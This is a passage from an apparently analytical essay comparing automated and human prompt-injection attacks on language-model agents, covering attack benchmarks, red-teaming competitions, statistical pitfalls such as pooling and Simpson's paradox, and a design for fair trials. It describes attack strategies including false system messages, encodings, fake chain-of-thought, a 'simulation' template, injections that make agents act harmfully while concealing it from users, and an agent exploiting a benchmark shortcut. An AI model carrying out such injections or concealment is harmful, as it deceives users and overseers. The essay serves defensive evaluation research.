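| Kimi K2.6 (v45) | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, without the shortcut (v78) | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| I-GCG with LSGM, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 (v38) | 1.89 | 3.64 |

v13 is the best method in the table by the benchmark's measure, and it does even better on new targets than on the old ones because its shortcut works for any target. But v13 fell behind the tuned baselines on Meta-SecAlign-70B. GPT-5.5's best method without the shortcut succeeded in 92% of cases on that model, compared with 82% for the best baseline. That gap is only five cases, which is weak evidence by itself.

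The shortcut disproves Panfilov and colleagues' argument that a method can succeed on random tokens only by optimising well. They call it valid but unintended and leave it out of the main comparison, which is reasonable, since they wanted new search algorithms. But they could recognise it because it was obvious from GPT-5.5's code. A subtler exploit of the same task might have been mistaken for a breakthrough, and only the test on a different task would have exposed it. Nasr and colleagues' attack on StruQ, in which the attacking model learned to repeat the target string, exploited the same tendency of language models.

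### From a clean benchmark to real defences

The random-token task suits an agent unusually well because the code is tidy, every run returns a score, and someone has already expressed the goal of breaking the model as a number to minimise. People testing a new defence seldom start with these advantages.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can produce adversarial examples that get past defences for image classifiers. According to the summary in *Claudini*, the best agents had a success rate of 75% on defences written in the style of capture-the-flag contests (security exercises) and 21% on real ones. The real defences come as research code, which the agent first has to understand and get working.

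The two benchmarks test different skills. An agent in *AutoAdvExBench* attacks one particular defence, while an agent in *Claudini* writes an algorithm meant to work on many models. The 21% also comes from a 2025 publication, and today's agents would probably do better. Still, the gap between 21% and 75% is a reason not to assume that an agent that excels in a prepared environment would do as well at breaking someone else's defence.

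### A minimum test for defences?

Panfilov and colleagues propose that any new defence should at least withstand attacks developed by autoresearch. They argue that if a defence can't, its claims to robustness aren't credible.

The argument for adaptive attacks applies here too, because a successful attack shows a weakness whether a person or an AI agent designed it. Developers have little incentive to spend weeks breaking their own defence, but if an agent can do the work over a weekend, the time it takes is no longer an excuse for skipping it. The released code also lets others repeat the test, which they can't do with most adaptive attacks.

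But the experiments don't include a defence that needed testing with agent-written attacks. Published algorithms succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the safeguard model and 82% against Meta-SecAlign, which is enough to show that neither is robust. An agent's attack would change the verdict on a defence that stops nearly all tuned published attacks but fails against a new one. The first version's figures for the safeguard model came close to this, with 40% for the agent's attacks and at most 10% for published ones, but the revised figures don't.

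The method also has limited coverage because it needs the target's gradients and a fixed text to force the target to produce. It can be extended to detectors that are neural networks, as Zhan and colleagues showed by adding the detector's output to the loss, but a rule in ordinary code that blocks a payment has no gradient. Even where gradients exist, they may not give the strongest attack. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, TAP, which writes fluent text, succeeded almost twice as often as the gradient-based GCG. A developer who ran only gradient-based autoresearch could therefore pass the minimum test with an agent that still follows injected instructions in a polite, well-written notice.

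Saying that a defence "withstood autoresearch" is no more informative than saying it "withstood an adaptive attack" unless the developer also names the agent, the starting library, the number of rounds and the score the agent was optimising. GLM-5.1 wrote nothing better than the tuned baselines, and GPT-5.5 made no progress without the library, so Opus with all 33 methods might break a defence that survived either of these runs. The standard would also rise with every new model, so developers would have to retest a defence that passed last year.

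It would be sensible to test defences with tuned versions of the published attacks first, since these need few resources and would have been enough in both of these cases, and to use an agent if they fail. There is firmer support for the researchers' advice that people who publish new attacks should tune the old methods as thoroughly as the new one before claiming an advance. Tuning alone lowered the figure for I-GCG with LSGM from 4.02 to 2.45, which shows how much a comparison can exaggerate a new attack's advantage when the older methods are not tuned as well.

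## Automated attacks compared with human attackers

A developer whose defence has survived tuned algorithms still has to decide whether to pay people to attack it. Two published comparisons differ on whether people or automated attacks succeed more often, but their results are compatible because they count human attackers differently. Nasr and colleagues treated hundreds of people as a single attacker and found that they broke 100% of a set of scenarios, while an automated search broke 69%. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) counts each person separately and reports success rates of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones.

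### One person, the best person or a crowd

A study can report the average success rate of individual human attackers, the rate of the best one, or the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. If people may use scripts or language models, the study measures the person and the tool together. For automated attacks, a study can similarly report a single run or count a success if any of several runs succeeds.

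Pooling attackers' results can greatly raise the measured success rate. Suppose 50 people attack a scenario independently and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. A program that breaks the same scenario in 60% of its runs looks much weaker than this group, although it is six times as likely to succeed as any one member. Five independent runs of the program would have a 99% chance of at least one success. This is the same calculation as top-1 of K, with people or runs in place of attempts.

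Real crowds gain less than this because their members know the same techniques. Pooling attackers' results is still right for some questions. For example, the owner of a public assistant needs to know whether any attacker can succeed, because anyone can attack it.

### The 29 shared scenarios

Nasr and colleagues' competition had 40 challenges built on AgentDojo, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants saw the user's task and the attacker's task and typed an injection into a text box. They then saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and whether the attack had worked.

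In 29 cases, the competition and the search attack faced the same scenario, defence and model.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 broken |
|---|---|
| All participants pooled | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| One search run, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The automated search succeeded in 20 of the 29 scenarios, or 69%. The best human participant's 75% doesn't correspond exactly to a whole number of scenarios, but the closest is 22, so that person beat the search by about two scenarios. There were only three participants, and the search might have done better than their average.

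The 29 are also less varied than they might seem, because the organisers chose one pair of tasks for each defence and combined it with several models. A contestant who found a text that worked well on one model could try it on the others.

The comparison favoured the crowd, because up to a few hundred people attacked each scenario, while the search had one run with no restart. Because the search's results vary widely between runs, Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to do much better. If every run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, three runs would break 97% of them. If the search could never break the nine scenarios it missed, three runs would still break 69%. The true figure is probably between the two.

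Nasr and colleagues also conclude that people needed fewer queries than the program, with the best participant using as few as 50. This comparison seems to count queries per participant. If 200 people each send 50 queries on a scenario, the group sends 10,000 in total, far more than the program's 800.

Other differences favoured the program. Contestants saw pseudonyms instead of model names and didn't know that some challenges had a defence, whereas the program received the detectors' verdicts and confidence scores. The competition also set contestants a stricter goal, which was to complete both tasks. Contestants could also lose interest in a scenario.

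### Higher success rates with a defence than without

The competition's success rates per submission look very different. Each defence had two challenges with the same pair of tasks, one with the defence and one without. The table shows the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off.

| Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28.8% | 43.7% |
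| PromptGuard | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Taken at face value, the result means that Spotlighting made the model much easier to attack. Across the five defences and all the models, the attack success rate rose in 17 of 30 comparisons, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 3.

A rate per submission depends on who submits and how often, however. In this invented example, the defence makes attacks by both novices and experts less successful:

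| | Novices | Experts | All submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 180 of 900 (20%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |
| With the defence | 75 of 500 (15%) | 375 of 500 (75%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

The overall rate rises from 26% to 45% because experts make more of the submissions. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It could arise in a competition if novices gave up sooner on the defended challenge while experts kept going.

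The prizes gave contestants with a working injection good reason to shorten it and submit it again. A successful submission earned 5,000 points minus its token count, and the shortest successful text in each challenge won $200. Twenty shortened versions that still work count as 20 successes, although they contain one idea. Versions cut too far count as failures, so the prizes could raise or lower the success rate.

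A change in what contestants submit can greatly raise the attack success rate, as the detector results show. The rate more than doubled with PromptGuard switched on, even though PromptGuard can only block a tool's output and can't make a given injection more persuasive. Contestants must therefore have submitted different texts, or the same texts in different proportions.

Spotlighting changes what the model reads, so it could conceivably do harm. Nasr and colleagues' fixed template partly tests this, because its text is the same with and without the defence. The template did not succeed more often with Spotlighting than without it on any of the four models they tried, but these did not include Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best test would replay all the submissions from both challenges against both versions of the agent.

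The organisers could use the competition's logs to test the other explanations. They could check for differences in skill by comparing only people who attempted both versions, and remove the effect of trimming by counting each person's submissions only up to the first success. Neither check is possible from the published tables, which give percentages without the number of submissions or people. One explanation, that experts sought out the defended challenges, is unlikely because contestants weren't told which challenges were defended.

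### What a larger competition counted

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a bigger competition, which Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operate a graphical interface.

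The attacker controlled one fixed passage in a document, message or web page. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. A program checked the action and a language model graded the answer. Requiring concealment makes success harder than in AgentDojo, where an attack can succeed even if the agent tells the user everything.

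Dziemian and colleagues distinguish chats from submissions. In a chat, the contestant tries an attack and sees the agent's response. The contestant can then submit the attack for judging or keep working on it. After the organisers removed exact duplicates, 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes remained. The success rate is 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission. The paper uses the rate per chat, which is the better choice because contestants mostly submit attacks that already seem to have worked.

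In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the system judged every submission, so a submission there corresponds more closely to a chat here. Comparing the two competitions' rates per submission would therefore mean comparing first drafts from their competition with attacks that participants here had already screened.

The success rate also depends on whether it is counted per chat or per scenario. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of chats, but the crowd broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded in 8.5% of chats, and the crowd broke it in all 37 scenarios. The contrast was even greater in the earlier competition behind the ART benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that contestants made 1.8 million attacks, of which just over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The benchmark built from those attacks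 then had a success rate of nearly 100% against every agent tested.

A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results of the 2026 competition, so the crowd was far from a group of equal, independent attackers. One contestant's template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that contestant, the crowd would have had many fewer successes, though others might have broken the same scenarios in other ways.

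A crowd of human attackers also gets credit for lucky successes. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. A program that has to submit a single final text has far fewer chances to be lucky.

Red-teaming competitions are still useful for finding weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them particularly for models that already resist known fixed attacks, because real attackers keep looking for new ones.

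### Who chooses to automate

Mulla and colleagues' data come from Crucible, a website run by the company Dreadnode, where people try to extract secrets from language models or make them misuse tools. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Most of the target models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now very old. The attackers typed directly to the model, so the attempts were direct injections and jailbreaks.

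The paper counts each pairing of a user with a challenge once, as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Of about 6,600 pairs, 347 (5.2%) involved some automation, though the paper describes this as a share of users. People solved 76.9% of the challenges they attacked only with automation and 63.1% of those where they combined automated and manual sessions. The headline figure of 69.5% covers both groups, so it measures the success of people using programs rather than of programs working alone.

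Users chose whether to automate, so they may have done it where it was likely to work. Mulla and colleagues point out that people who can solve a challenge by hand in minutes have no reason to write a script, and that difficult challenges attract more automation. That difference in difficulty would make automation seem less effective than it is.

Judging roughly from the paper's results for each challenge, the choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap. If manual users had faced the same mix of challenges as those who automated, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost the same as their actual 47.6%. No one solved two of the challenges by hand, though only about 20 people tried. Without those two, the gap narrows from 22 points to about 17.

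Differences between the people who use each method are harder to rule out. Someone who writes a script for a puzzle is probably more skilled and determined than someone who types a few messages and leaves, and might have done better by hand as well. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes this pattern in a 2026 hacking contest, where AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 entries, mostly alongside the strongest people, while weaker teams tended not to use them.

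The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to the problem. Crucible doesn't record whether a person or a script sent a message, so they inferred it. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. For less obvious cases, they used two language models and a statistical classifier that relied most heavily on the number of requests. As a result, people who gave up early were almost automatically counted as manual attackers.

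Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. That difference alone could produce a large gap in success rates, even if the attack texts were equally good. The extra attempts are a benefit of automation, since few people would type 472 messages, but they also mean that the 69.5% success rate isn't evidence that scripts write better attacks.

The paper's speed figures have a similar weakness. The median time was 1.5 minutes for users who succeeded manually and 11.6 minutes for those who succeeded with automation, but people who solved a challenge in 1.5 minutes had no time to automate.

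### A trained attacker on the competition's scenarios

In a more recent comparison, OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, far outperformed human attackers. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, took scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, removed the human-written injections and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's average success rate was about the same as the human contestants' when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. Its success rate was higher when it could test its attacks first, but still below GPT-Red's.

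Unlike the comparison with 29 scenarios, this one averages human attacks instead of pooling them. GPT-Red also had advantages over the contestants. It submits one final text after practising on the target, and its practice attempts don't count. If the human average covers every chat, as the competition's own success rates do, it includes people's drafts, while GPT-Red's average includes only finished attacks. GPT-Red can receive feedback from judge models and often the probabilities of the target's tokens, whereas contestants had only the agent's responses until they asked for a verdict. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, probably including GPT-5.1.

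Wallace and colleagues don't claim that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it never considers. Their tests of GPT-5.6 also show why saved human attacks are a poor substitute for people. When they replayed attacks from the competition, none really succeeded, while GPT-Red, attacking live in the same kind of scenario, still had a success rate of just under 4%. Live human attackers might also have succeeded. (The saved attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark did sometimes succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of saved attacks matters too.)

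### Where the two cases differ

One argument that people still find more attacks than automated search is that the crowd broke all 29 scenarios, including nine that the search failed to break, without knowing about the defences. Nasr and colleagues also noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks, only known ones such as encodings, false system messages and other languages. A defence that passes automated tests may therefore still fail after public release.

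People who think automation finds more can point out that the search beat two of the three people who did the same amount of work. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken, and in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments a stronger attacking model broke scenarios that weaker ones couldn't. GPT-Red has already outperformed the average contestant. A program can also attack every new version of a product overnight, whereas a competition takes weeks to run and months to organise.

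Most of these claims can be true together. The first disagreement is about whether to compare automated attacks with a crowd or an individual. A crowd of hundreds can beat an automated attack that would beat nearly all of its members individually. The comparison with a crowd is the relevant one for a public product, but a company deciding whether to hire one tester or buy computing time needs the comparison with an individual.

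The two sides also mean different things by "more". It can mean more scenarios broken from a fixed list, and there programs are catching up with people or already ahead. It can also mean more kinds of attack, including ones the benchmark's designers never thought of, which the experiments above barely measure. The evidence that programs find new kinds of attack is mixed. GPT-Red found the "Fake Chain-of-Thought" method on its own, and Wallace and colleagues believe it was new at the time. But contestants in the late-2025 competition also used false reasoning in nearly 14,000 attacks, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

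Finally, comparing automated and human attackers fairly requires a common measure of effort. Prize money greatly understates human effort. The $40,000 in prizes at the 2026 competition comes to about $4.60 per successful attack. But if each chat took two minutes, contestants spent about 9,000 hours, which would have cost well over a million dollars at professional rates.

### A fair trial

The best model for a fair comparison of human and automated attackers comes from ordinary computer security. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack the same university network of about 8,000 machines. A similar trial for prompt injection would need paid people and automated programs to attack the same agents under the same rules.

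The organisers should draw the scenarios at random from a larger set that neither side has seen, and use a target that the program hasn't trained against. They should assign people to scenarios instead of letting them choose. Another randomly chosen group should work with the program. This would separate the benefit of automation from the skill of the people who choose to automate, which isn't possible with Crucible's data.

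Human and automated attackers need the same description of the defence and the same success criterion. Their written instructions also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for AI agents commonly tell them to disregard constraints, while those for people vary considerably. It also found that people are usually judged after they have finished, whereas agents receive scores as they work. In a fair trial, either both sides see the judge's score after each attempt or neither does. The same applies to a detector's confidence and the target's token probabilities.

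Attackers could stop at their first success that still works when repeated, or at a fixed limit on queries and working time. Payment should depend only on the number of scenarios broken, with no bonus for short texts. People will want to abandon scenarios that seem hopeless, so the organisers should either pay them to use the whole limit or record a failure when they stop. Treating these cases as censored would be wrong, because people's reasons for giving up are closely related to how difficult the scenario is.

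Each scenario needs many people and many runs of the program. If $k$ of $M$ people succeed, the formula given earlier for stored runs also gives the chance that a random group of $N$ people includes a success. Suppose 20 people attack a scenario and five succeed. One random person then has a 25% chance of success, and a group of three has a 60% chance. If 12 of 20 program runs succeed, one random run has a 60% chance and a group of three has a 95% chance. Averaging over all scenarios gives a curve for people and a curve for the program, and readers can choose the group size that matches their question. The curve for people describes a team whose members don't talk to each other, so a team that works together might do better.

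To compare the curves at equal cost, the organisers have to record effort on both sides. For people, this means hours, wages and any practice. For a program, it means queries, tokens, computing time, training and the hours engineers spend setting it up.

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Seven experts spent 144 hours in total attacking it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. The study also ran two automated attackers on the same benchmark, one based on reinforcement learning and one on an agent that revises whole injections. The main results pool the attacks that people and programs found. This makes the test of the defence stricter, but readers can't tell from the pooled rate whether people or programs found more.

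A person paid $140 an hour who spends two hours on a scenario costs $280. If one run of an attack program costs $20, 14 runs cost the same. Fourteen runs will usually beat one person in scenarios the program can break, but extra runs don't help in scenarios where it always fails. The organisers should therefore publish results for each scenario as well as averages, so that readers can see which scenarios only people or only the program broke.

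A fixed list of scenarios can't measure whether people or programs produce more new kinds of attack. The trial needs a second part in which both can choose where to plant the injection and what to make the agent do. Reviewers who don't know whether a person or a program wrote each attack would then group attacks that share an idea and count the distinct ideas that work.
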